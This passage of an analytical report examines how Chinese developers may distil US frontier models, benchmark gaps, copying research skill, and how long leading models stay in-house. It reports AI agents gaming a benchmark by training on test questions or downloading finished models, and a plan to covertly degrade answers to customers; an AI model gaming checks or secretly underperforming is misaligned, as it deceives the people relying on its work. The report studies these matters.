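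Training on a rival's outputs could produce this pattern. The questions in a public benchmark are on the internet, so a distiller that assembles prompts from existing collections may include some of them, by accident or on purpose, and the teacher then supplies worked solutions. Even if the distiller removes every test question, the remaining prompts may closely resemble the test. For example, SWE-Bench Verified consists of reported faults in 12 public software projects. A distiller could ask Claude to repair thousands of other faults in the same 12 projects, and the student would learn how those projects organise their code. The student would then score higher on the benchmark, but might be no better at repairing a company's private software.

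A developer can also end up with much higher scores on public benchmarks than on unpublished ones without distilling anything. It can write its own practice problems, hire people to write them, or keep adjusting its training until the public scores improve. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that many companies buy training data aimed at benchmarks where they trail. He adds that public rankings directly affect Zhipu's share price. A wide gap is therefore a reason to distrust the public scores, but it doesn't show that the model was distilled.

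CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 also show that secrecy is only part of the explanation.

| Test | Published? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| Doctoral-level science (GPQA Diamond) | yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Verified) | yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF Archive Diamond) | yes | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
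| Attacks on a browser component (ExploitBench) | yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | no | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

Some of the difference between results on public and unpublished tests probably comes from the tests' age and difficulty. GLM-5.2 did poorly on both hacking tests even though they are public. All three models scored close to full marks on the mathematics test, so it could not have revealed a gap even if nobody had trained for it.

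A broader comparison still finds that open models lag much further on private benchmarks than on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the team that runs WeirdML, an unpublished programming test, covers eight private and nine public benchmarks. For each benchmark, the team set thresholds, usually every 5%, and measured how long after a closed model an open model passed each one. Open models were about eight to ten months behind on the private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the public ones. The results were much the same for Chinese open models alone, at least back to mid-2024.

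The longer figure may be somewhat too long. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and the hosted versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals. Some of the private tests had also been partly exposed to US companies. The WeirdML team nevertheless suspects that the lag on real work is even longer, because developers tend to train on the kinds of task that appear in tests. Epoch AI acknowledges that its four-month average may be too short, partly because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

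### Disagreement over the cause

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The Straits Times reported that two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since Washington has threatened sanctions over distillation and the developers want credit for their work. The two positions are closer than they sound, because distillation could be the largest of several factors and still account for less than half of the progress.

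The gap between the best US and Chinese models narrowed fastest before most of the documented copying took place, which doesn't fit Washington's view very well. SCSP, reading approximate values off an Epoch AI chart, puts the gap at about 26 points in September 2023, about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and about 9 by November 2025. The WeirdML team also found that the lag was shortest around R1's release and has grown since. The US security agencies trace the extraction campaigns to late 2024, and most of the exchanges Anthropic has counted took place in 2026.

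This is only weak evidence against distillation. Earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and R1's base model had learned from web pages that contained some answers from OpenAI's models. US companies were also improving faster by 2025, so without distillation the gap might have widened much more. SCSP cautions that benchmark results can't separate Chinese developers' own progress from what they gained by copying. But anyone who attributes the narrowing to copying has to explain why the gap narrowed most when the known campaigns were small or had not begun.

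### Other ways to catch up

Followers can learn a great deal without querying a rival's model. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a detailed account of its training, so any developer could study the method or build on the model. Engineers who change jobs take their experience with them. Lambert also points to Zhipu's close ties with Tsinghua University in Beijing, which give it a supply of capable researchers.

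Lambert thinks distillation is not the major factor in Chinese developers' progress, and his main example is GLM-5.3, which Zhipu announced in August 2026. It used the same base model as GLM-5.2, with about 750 billion parameters, and differed only in its much longer post-training. It beat the far larger Kimi K3 on many benchmarks, and Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on some. Zhipu said it had used more training environments, more varied tasks and more computing power. Lambert argues that a developer can't simply distil those environments, the systems that run them at scale, or the algorithms that combine them.

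A strong model can help to write training environments, which weakens this argument. Alibaba allegedly used Claude this way, and Anthropic's claim that distilled material went into GLM-5.3 and Zhipu's statement that post-training made the difference could both be true. Lambert's point about systems and algorithms is stronger, because a developer that collected a million exchanges would still need the chips, software and skill to run reinforcement learning on a model of that size.

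He gives several other reasons why Chinese models keep up:

- American data companies have begun selling training environments to Chinese developers, possibly the same ones that leading US developers use.
- Zhipu can concentrate on the most valuable uses, such as coding, while OpenAI and Anthropic serve a wider range of customers. Its flagship models have also worked only with text.
- Zhipu probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months.

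Lambert thinks the difference in release times is probably the most important of these, and it makes the followers look closer than they are. Suppose a US company finishes a model in January and releases it in April after testing. A Chinese company finishes an equally capable one in August and releases it the same week. The releases are four months apart, but the Chinese company reached that level of capability seven months after the US company. The gap looks three months shorter because the US company spent longer testing, not because of better research or distillation.

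The computing needed to reach a given level of capability also falls quickly, which helps every follower. In Epoch AI's May data, DeepSeek's V3 outscored the original GPT-4 in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4's release, with about a sixth of the estimated training computing. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B outscored Claude 3.7 Sonnet in July 2025, only five months after Sonnet's release, with about a seventh of the estimated training computing.

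The GPT-4 comparison implies that the computing needed for a given score falls about threefold a year, and the Claude comparison implies about a hundredfold. Two pairs of models are far too few to settle on a rate. Outsiders estimated the figures for closed models, and a company in a hurry may train its model wastefully, which makes the next company's efficiency gain look larger than it is. At the slower rate, a follower could still match a leading model after two years with about a ninth of the computing.

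Distillation may itself be one of the reasons costs fall, because good answers from a stronger model can spare a follower some of the expensive trial and error in post-training. But most of the computing in Epoch AI's estimates probably went into pre-training, where savings have to come mainly from other sources, such as better data and model designs. The improvements that Moonshot credits for K3 are of this kind.

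### What weak hacking skills might reveal

If Chinese models owe most of their ability to distillation, they should be weak in subjects that US providers won't let customers ask about. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* explains K3's uneven results this way. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about hacking, so a developer that trained on Claude's outputs would collect many examples of ordinary programming but very few of advanced hacking.

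UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American institutes, tested K3 together in July 2026. In ExploitBench's 41 tasks, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. The leading US models achieved it in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading US models reached step 28.5. The institutes had switched off the US models' outer safeguards, so the results included skills that paying customers could not have extracted.

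The Decoder's explanation is plausible, but K3 might have had little training in hacking of any kind. The evidence for its strength in other subjects also comes largely from public benchmarks, on which Chinese models tend to do best. The institutes' joint evaluation covered only hacking, so it can't show whether K3 would also fall behind on an unpublished test of ordinary programming.

GLM-5.2 is a counterexample to The Decoder's idea that missing training data should make a model weaker at hacking than it is overall. CAISI placed it about six months behind overall but only four months behind on hacking. Zhipu may have collected hacking material from older models with looser safeguards, such as Opus 4.6, or developed the skill on its own. The idea could therefore still be right about Moonshot without applying to Chinese developers in general.

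### What happened when the defences tightened

The stronger defences that Anthropic described in October 2026 made it easier to test how much distillation matters. If it matters a great deal, developers that lose access to US models' outputs should slow down.

Reuters reported on 26 November that Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), one person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Zhipu didn't immediately respond to a request for comment.

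Boursorama's version of the Reuters report, *Selon certaines sources, les restrictions américaines sur les puces électroniques*, includes a similar claim about Moonshot. A source said that the safeguards had slowed the company's development by making training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models harder to get. Moonshot had therefore begun to extract data from Google's and Meta's models, whose latest versions had become good enough to be worth copying. If this is true, Moonshot valued such data enough to look for it elsewhere, and two companies' defences may only lead distillers to copy a third company's models, though these may be weaker.

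These reports are the most direct evidence so far that distillation affects how quickly followers progress, but they come from anonymous sources. Only one person blamed the safeguards for Zhipu's delay, and only in part. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model before it, and such a large increase might well have caused a delay anyway. Insiders may also prefer to blame an American obstacle for a delay that had other causes.

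On 19 November, the same month, the US Commerce Department began to require licences for large amounts of advanced computing that overseas data centres provide to Chinese companies. Zhipu had still hoped to finish training and release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the source thought the new rule could push this into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The delay from November to the end of the year therefore seems to have begun before the rule took effect. If so, the safeguards explain part of a delay of about a month, and the computing restrictions could add considerably more.

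Moonshot's expectations also suggest that computing matters more than distillation. It has released a major model about every six months: K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July. According to Boursorama, the company expects this interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. If tighter defences against distillation instead added one month to each cycle, and each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would make six-sevenths of its usual progress. It would lose just under two months of progress a year, which would be a real setback but much less than the six months it would lose if the interval doubled.

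Zhipu also kept releasing models, launching GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It built GLM-5.4 on its existing 750-billion-parameter model and says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm this, Zhipu made substantial progress about six weeks after Anthropic announced its new defences. But the company may have trained GLM-5.4 on exchanges it had collected before the announcement, and its claim about matching larger models does not show that it kept pace with the leading US ones.

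Kyle Chan expects defences against distillation to affect interim releases first because they interfere with post-training. He told VOA that restrictions on remote computing would greatly affect the long pre-training runs that flagship models need.

Zhipu's November releases don't fit this prediction neatly. The interim model came out, while the flagship was late, partly because of the safeguards. But flagship models also need post-training, and a new base model needs more of it than one Zhipu has already refined through several versions. An interim release might also have been weaker than planned without being late, so release dates alone can't settle the question.

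Chan expects the gap between Chinese and US models to widen in the near term. If it does, the overall lag won't show which restriction was responsible, but comparing Chinese developers might. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, while other developers combine Nvidia and Chinese hardware. DeepSeek has been working with the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. If DeepSeek's models fall further behind on unpublished tests along with Moonshot's and Alibaba's, lost access to US models' outputs becomes a more likely cause, although trouble with Huawei's chips could have the same effect. If only Moonshot's and Alibaba's models fall further behind, the restrictions on computing are the better explanation.

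## Can the ability to do AI research be copied from a model's outputs?

A trailing developer can probably copy much of the engineering in AI research, because engineering leaves a detailed record and a program can often check the result. It is much less clear that a developer can copy the judgement behind a research project, and the leading models had little of that judgement in mid-2026. In tests published in November 2026, the best Chinese models came close to American ones at research engineering, but the tests don't show how much distillation contributed.

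### Five parts of the work

The sixty-odd tasks on Epoch AI's list (section 1) fall roughly under five skills. The last column of the table is inferred from how the training methods work, not measured.

| Skill | What the outputs contain | Can a program check it? | Prospects for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging code | nearly everything | yes, with tests | good by imitation, and reinforcement learning can add more |
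| Making training faster | the code | yes, by timing it | good, especially by reinforcement learning |
| Running and reading experiments | commands, results and conclusions | the running, but only some of the reading | good for running, mixed for reading |
| Choosing what to try | the proposal, but few of the reasons for it | rarely | poor by imitation, and reinforcement learning needs a reliable grader |
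| Keeping a long project on course | every step, in long and expensive records | only if the project has a measurable goal | uncertain |

The reported campaigns aimed mostly at skills that are easy to check. Anthropic says Alibaba's campaign targeted software engineering, kernel development, agentic work and long tasks. A kernel is a small program that controls how a chip carries out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Another program can grade a new kernel just by checking that it gives the same answers as the old one and timing both. Agents already do well at problems like this. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several projects in which agents beat human experts at raising a score on a fixed measure, including one on training a small language model faster.

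When a customer asks Claude for a faster kernel, Claude applies its general skill to the customer's own code. The customer probably learns little about the methods Anthropic uses to train Claude, and those methods may be more useful to a competitor than help with a kernel.

Records of experiments can teach a student model a lot. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes part of one, in which Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours on a single H100 chip to make a small Google base model better at programming. The agent gathered about 203,000 training examples and wrote code to remove any that overlapped with the test. Its first training run was only 38% complete when it hit a time limit after almost six hours. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again and fixed an error caused by a missing file. After one more run, the small model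 scored 37.3% on the programming test, up from zero. Training a student model on this record would expose it to both the bad plan and the recovery.

Agents can raise an automatic score by cheating, though. Rank and colleagues also caught agents training on the test questions, or downloading a finished model instead of training their own. Reinforcement learning would reward both tricks unless the developer had some other way to detect them.

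Choosing what to try is the hardest skill to see from outside. A customer sees the model's proposal, but the alternatives it rejected are mostly in the hidden reasoning trace. The result may take weeks of computing, and a failed experiment may still have been worth trying.

Distillation might still improve a student's planning indirectly. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects. If general reasoning carries over that widely, a student could get better at planning research without seeing many research plans. But Anthropic gave no figures and didn't mention testing research planning.

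Trailing developers want models that can handle long projects. According to *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4*, developers have competed over hours of autonomous work since late 2025, and Moonshot has steadily extended how long its models can work alone. Records of such projects are expensive to collect because a single project may take hundreds of exchanges.

Some trailing developers also had Claude do research work directly. Anthropic says that SenseTime used it to write a distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs, and that Zhipu used it to write training tasks with solutions and tests. This suggests that the companies' own models were worse at such work or less reliable, although some engineers may have preferred a familiar tool.

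### How followers' models perform on research tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and some come from RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems.

As of May 2026, the last Chinese model in METR's log of updates is Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, added in November 2025, so we can't tell from METR's figures whether K3 or GLM-5.2 has caught up. A reader's comment on *how far behind are open models* puts K2 Thinking's time horizon at 58 minutes, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, though that model was nine months older. GPT-5, three months older than K2 Thinking, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

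METR's earlier tests found a shorter lag in general autonomous work. In *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), V3 matched the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was six months older. *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) found that R1 performed roughly as well as the leading models of September 2024, four months before R1's release. Both DeepSeek models looked weaker on METR's AI research tasks. R1 did about as well as GPT-4o, which was eight months older, and V3 did about as well as Claude 3 Opus, which was nine months older.

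PostTrainBench offers a more recent comparison. An agent gets ten hours and one chip to improve a small base model on one of seven tests. The overall score is a weighted average across the seven tests and four base models. The base models score 7.5 without any training, and the versions their developers post-trained score 51.1. Rank and colleagues published the first results in March 2026, and *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported newer ones in November.

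| Results published | Leading US models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6: 23.2; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 21.6 | GLM-5: 13.9; Kimi K2.5: 10.3; MiniMax M2.5: 9.5; Qwen3 Max: 7.4 |
| November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 36.2; Claude Opus 4.8: 32.9 | Kimi K3: 32.0; GLM-5.2: 31.7 |

The best Chinese score rose from 60% of the best American one to 88%. In November, K3 and GLM-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.7 (28.6) and GPT-5.5 (27.2), both from April 2026. They therefore trailed by less than three months on this benchmark, while GLM-5.2 trailed by four to seven months on most of the independent tests in section 5.

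Some of this narrowing may come from the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and keeps it working. In March, Rank's team ran each Chinese model only once, mostly in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold. Switching from OpenAI's own scaffold to OpenCode cut GPT-5.1 Codex Max's score from 19.7 to 7.7, although a similar switch made no difference to Claude Opus 4.5. In the November comparison, the Chinese models ran in Claude Code instead. That comparison also left out Claude Fable 5, so it understates what the leaders could do. PostTrainBench had been public since March, which gave every developer time to practise on it.

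K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on four of the seven tests but did far worse on calling software functions correctly, where the models K3 trained scored 9.7 and those GPT-5.6 Sol trained scored 94.4. Without that test, K3 would have had the higher overall score. Scores on this test vary a lot between runs, so K3 may have been unlucky, or it may be good at research engineering but sometimes fail completely at a routine task.

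A better scaffold raised scores more than a better model did. *TrainExplorer*, written partly by Alibaba staff, describes a system in which one agent proposes a change, another carries it out and a third works out what the change did. Before they start, a planning agent consults a library of more than 300 research papers and lists approaches that might suit the task. With this system, GLM-5.2's score rose from 31.7 to 39.0, higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's in OpenAI's scaffold. The older GLM-4.7, which in March had done no better than leaving the base models untrained, reached 33.4 with a tool that helped it create training data.

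The planning step partly makes up for weak judgement about what to try. In Claude Code, GLM-5.2 tended to make small adjustments to its first strategy, but in the new system it switched strategies about four times as often. In a test on one base model, removing the planning step lowered the score from 37.8 to 32.5. A follower can therefore get some of its research ideas from published papers, without distilling a rival's model. But papers don't include methods that the leading developers have kept secret, and GPT-5.6 Sol might improve just as much in the same system, which the researchers didn't test.

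### What MiniMax says about automating its own research

At least one trailing developer, MiniMax, says its model M2.7 already does about 30% to 50% of the work in certain research and development settings, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (18 March 2026).

MiniMax links the figure to its reinforcement learning team. According to the company, a researcher there discusses an idea for an experiment with an agent, which then reviews the literature, prepares the data, launches and monitors the run, reads the logs, fixes bugs and analyses the results. People step in for critical decisions and discussions. MiniMax doesn't explain how it measured the share, and the figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 26%, which counts only work that Claude leads.

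MiniMax also had M2.7 improve a scaffold for programming tasks. The model worked alone for more than 100 rounds, studying failures, changing the code, running the tests and keeping or undoing each change. It found better sampling settings, wrote more specific instructions and added a check for agents stuck in loops. Scores on MiniMax's internal tests rose by 30%. The gain on other work is probably smaller, because M2.7 kept the changes that raised scores on those tests.

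In a third experiment, MiniMax entered M2.7 in 22 machine-learning competitions from MLE-bench, an OpenAI benchmark. The model had 24 hours per trial and won medals in an average of 66.6% of the competitions over three trials. MiniMax reports the same figure for Gemini 3.1, 71.2% for GPT-5.4 and 75.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus's lead over M2.7 is two competitions out of 22. MiniMax ran M2.7 in a scaffold it had built for the purpose, so the comparison may favor its own model.

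The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* notes that OpenAI, a leading developer, had recently made similar claims about GPT-5.3 Codex. OpenAI said early versions of the model helped its team find bugs during training, manage deployment and evaluate test results.

Distillation may have helped M2.7 reach this point. MiniMax's alleged campaign, which Anthropic disclosed less than a month before M2.7's release, targeted skills that M2.7 needs to run experiments, including coordinating several tools or agents. But Anthropic didn't say that MiniMax trained M2.7 on the outputs it collected, and MiniMax could have developed these skills through its own reinforcement learning.

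### What the leading models could not do

A distiller can't copy judgement that the teacher doesn't have. Kirgis and colleagues tested how much judgement a leading model had in mid-2026 by giving Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that weren't yet public. One was about the personalities language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and rented chips for each question. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

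The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions about this had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and the original authors said these ideas resembled their own early approaches. But the agents abandoned their best ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then argued that no approach of that kind could work, which one of the original authors called a huge leap from a few failed attempts.

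Criticism didn't fix the agents' work. AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When the team repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, most of it before it had begun to scale up a solution. Its paper had many of the same weaknesses.

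Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest models. Earlier trial runs without extended reasoning produced worse papers, so stronger models might do better.

The agents were good at the work of an assistant, which is mostly what AI did at Anthropic too (section 1). A follower that copied only the engineering ability might therefore get much of the benefit, but it would still need people who can judge which experiments are worth running.

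### Small errors on long tasks

A student can match its teacher closely on short tests and still fail at long projects far more often. Suppose a task takes *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result. Then:

probability of success = *p*ⁿ

A model that gets 99.5% of steps right will complete a 200-step task 37% of the time, while one that gets 99% right will complete it only 13% of the time. On a test of single steps, the two models would differ by only half a percentage point, and most people would consider them equal.

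Under the same assumptions, a model succeeds half the time on tasks of about 0.69 / (1 − *p*) steps. This length is 138 steps for the better model and 69 for the other, so doubling the error rate halves it.

METR's figures for K2 Thinking roughly fit this simple picture, in which mistakes come at a constant rate. A model that completes 58-minute tasks half the time should then complete 19-minute tasks 80% of the time, and the figure in the reader's comment is 15 minutes. By the same reasoning, K2 Thinking made fatal mistakes about 2.4 times as often as GPT-5. GLM-5.2's stall partway through a simulated network attack (section 5) might be another example.

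Pure imitation can make the problem worse, since the student never practises recovering from its own mistakes (section 2).

In practice, many mistakes aren't fatal. A programmer who mistypes a name gets an error message and fixes it. If tests catch four out of five mistakes in time for the model to correct them, the two error rates fall to 0.1% and 0.2% per step. The models then complete the 200-step task 82% and 67% of the time. This makes the better model only about 1.2 times as likely to succeed, down from almost three times.

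A follower can also run the whole task several times. With *n* independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is now the chance of completing the whole task. Three attempts by the model that succeeds 13% of the time give a 35% chance, nearly the same as one attempt by the better model. But they cost three times as much, and the follower must be able to recognise which attempt worked.

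louismegatron, in *louismegatron's shortform*, applied this formula to METR's older data and concluded that Chinese models could match American models from around the same time by simply running twice, and still cost less. K2 Thinking against Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception.

The formula probably overstates the benefit of repeated attempts, because attempts by the same model aren't independent. METR reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and sometimes succeeded on the rest. Suppose it succeeded half the time on the tasks with mixed results. One attempt at each task would then solve about 50% of all the tasks and two attempts about 58%, whereas the formula predicts 75%. No number of attempts would solve more than about 67%, because GPT-5 always failed on the other third.

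Checking and retrying help least when the mistake is a bad decision. An agent can waste a week on a badly chosen experiment even if all its code passes its tests. Retrying the whole project three times produces three papers, and somebody has to judge which is best.

### Will research ability spread?

The argument that the ability to do AI research will spread is that most of this research is routine. Developers know which scores they want to raise, and much of the work is trying many small changes and keeping the ones that help. A trailing developer can start by training its model to imitate a leading one, then improve it through reinforcement learning. The narrowing gap on PostTrainBench and MiniMax's experience with its scaffold support this view. Anthropic's apparent doubling of pace (section 1) is perhaps stronger evidence. If AI can double the pace mainly by assisting people, a trailing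 developer could speed up a great deal without copying research judgement.

The opposing view is that abundant engineering makes judgement more valuable. If every developer has thousands of tireless engineers, the one that knows which experiments deserve the computing power will pull ahead. That knowledge comes partly from past experiments, including unpublished failures, and customers see little of it in a model's answers. Anthropic's redactions (section 1) also support this view. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues describe show that good engineering doesn't produce good research by itself. But the models they tested had so little judgement that these failures aren't evidence that judgement can't be copied. For now, it is mostly people at the leading companies who have this judgement, and trailing developers could acquire it by hiring them.

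If a future model has good judgement, a distiller might learn more by having it grade the student's proposals (section 2) than by copying its plans. Kirgis and colleagues raise the possibility that a reliable AI judge of research could drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning. Their AI reviewers found real faults, but both papers they reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. One of the outside reviewing tools also recommended accepting early drafts.

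The two views also differ on how much of the leading companies' progress comes from open-ended research and how much from steadily raising scores on known metrics. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If most progress comes from raising those scores, the skills that spread most easily are also the ones that matter most for progress.

None of these tests isolates the effect of distillation, because each compares finished models that differ in size, data and training. A cleaner experiment would give two copies of one base model the same reinforcement learning, but also train one of them on a rival's records of research work. Researchers would test both on PostTrainBench and on unpublished research questions, with graders who don't know which model wrote which paper. If distillation raised the first score but not the second, it would be passing on engineering skill but not research judgement.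 DeepSeek's comparison in section 2, between a distilled model and one trained by reinforcement learning alone, came close to this design, but it used mathematics, science and programming problems. Chinese developers could run the experiment with their own models, but they would have to admit what they had trained on to publish the result.

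## What can a follower reach when the best models are not on sale?

A follower can query only the models that a leading developer lets customers use. In 2026 the leading companies used new models in-house for weeks or months before selling them, and they blocked some of the models they sold from giving certain kinds of help. Information about a withheld model still gets out in other ways, but only stolen weights would give a follower the model itself.

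### What the leading developers held back in 2026

Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). The company announced the model on 7 April and gave access to a small set of cybersecurity partners. It planned no general release, because Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. This decision also kept followers from buying the model's help with ordinary programming or research.

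On 9 June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but adds classifiers that look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of leading language models. Anthropic's head of product management for research told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable because it had more confidence in its safeguards.

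The classifier for language-model development matters most to a follower that wants to automate research. Anthropic says the classifier narrowly targets work such as building pre-training pipelines, systems for training across many machines, and AI chips. The company says it worries that Claude would speed up developers whose models pose similar risks but have weaker safeguards. At launch, Anthropic planned to make Fable's answers to such requests subtly worse without telling the customer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that researchers were furious and that a day later the company said it would openly pass these requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff."

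OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra mainly concern hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced hacking features. A follower interested in research engineering loses little from these restrictions, although OpenAI warns that the safeguards may also interrupt unrelated work, including long-running agent tasks.

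OpenAI has withheld other models entirely. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by a model it had not released.

A company's staff can also have an advantage with a model already on sale, if they use it without the filters applied to customers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) therefore recommends calling a model "unreleased" when nobody outside the company can use it, and "internally deployed" whenever the company uses it, whether or not customers can too.

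### How long models stay in-house

Companies rarely publish the date on which staff start using a model, so most estimates come from scattered remarks.

| Model | Basis for the estimate | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | internal use and safety testing | about 6 months |
| o1 | existed by November 2023, released in September 2024 | 10 months |
| GPT-5 | METR's access before launch | at least 3 weeks |
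| Claude Mythos Preview | from first use by staff to general sale of Fable 5 | 3.5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | internal tests by 7 August, rollout from 3 September | at least 27 days |

The estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from Delaney and colleagues. The o1 estimate comes from Buck and Anders's post on Redwood Research's blog, *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* The date of Astra's tests comes from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis updated in 2026, adds that the developers of Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also appear to have used them internally before releasing them, but it gives no durations.

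According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model's knowledge extends to June 2026. Anthropic released it on 1 September. If its training data ended in June, staff can't have had the finished model for more than about three months before its release.

Buck and Anders think competition had shortened these periods, since OpenAI could probably no longer hold back a leading model for seven months. *Model access for third-parties*, a June 2026 post about outside safety researchers, expects the delay to grow again and guesses that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months, mainly because governments will have a larger role in release decisions.

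### Adding up the lag

Suppose a leading developer uses a new model in-house for two months and then puts it on sale. A follower spends a month and a half collecting replies and two months training its own model on them:

2 + 1.5 + 2 = 5.5 months

Suppose also that the length of task the leader's best model can complete doubles every four months. By the time the follower finishes, the leader's newest internal model can handle tasks longer than the follower's by a factor of

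2^(5.5 / 4) ≈ 2.6

If the follower's model completes ten-hour tasks half the time, the leader's completes tasks of about 26 hours equally often. All four inputs are illustrative. The calculation also assumes that the student fully matches its teacher, which overstates what distillation achieves, and that the follower adds nothing of its own, which understates what the follower can do. Changing one input at a time shows which matter most.

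| Change to the example | Lag in months | Ratio of task lengths |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| the leader sells the model after three weeks | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| the leader waits six months, as with GPT-4 | 9.5 | 5.2 |
| collecting and training take 37 days together | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| task length doubles every two months | 5.5 | 6.7 |

If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers (section 3), it had 37 days between the two launches to do so. A follower can work this fast because it can start collecting answers within a day of a release and begin training before the last ones arrive.

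Moonshot may have had even less time, which makes the US agencies' accusation harder to believe. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a late-June post on the AI Futures Notes blog, mentions that US export controls held up Fable's deployment. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* recalled that the model had been available for only about a day. Moonshot might still have saved some replies then, or collected them after Fable returned.

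Epoch AI measured the four-month lag (section 5) between public releases. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, acknowledge that the true gap is probably larger whenever closed developers hold better models back. Adding two months of in-house use would bring the lag to six months, close to the total in the example. The match is partly coincidence, because Epoch AI's figure reflects everything followers do to catch up, not just distillation.

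If AI speeds up AI research, the same delay in getting the best models leaves a follower further behind. *Model access for third-parties* gives a forecast in which the best internal model makes software research 2.8 times as fast in June 2028 and 84 times as fast in February 2029. Researchers using a model three months older would work about 2 and 9 times as fast on those dates, so the insiders' advantage would grow from a factor of 1.4 to more than 9. The author expects these numbers to overstate the gap for outside safety researchers, whose work AI may speed up less than it does software research. That caveat doesn't apply to a rival AI developer, which would be doing software research itself. The forecast is speculative, and the author put question marks beside the 2028 figures for older models.

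### Renting a rival's model as a researcher

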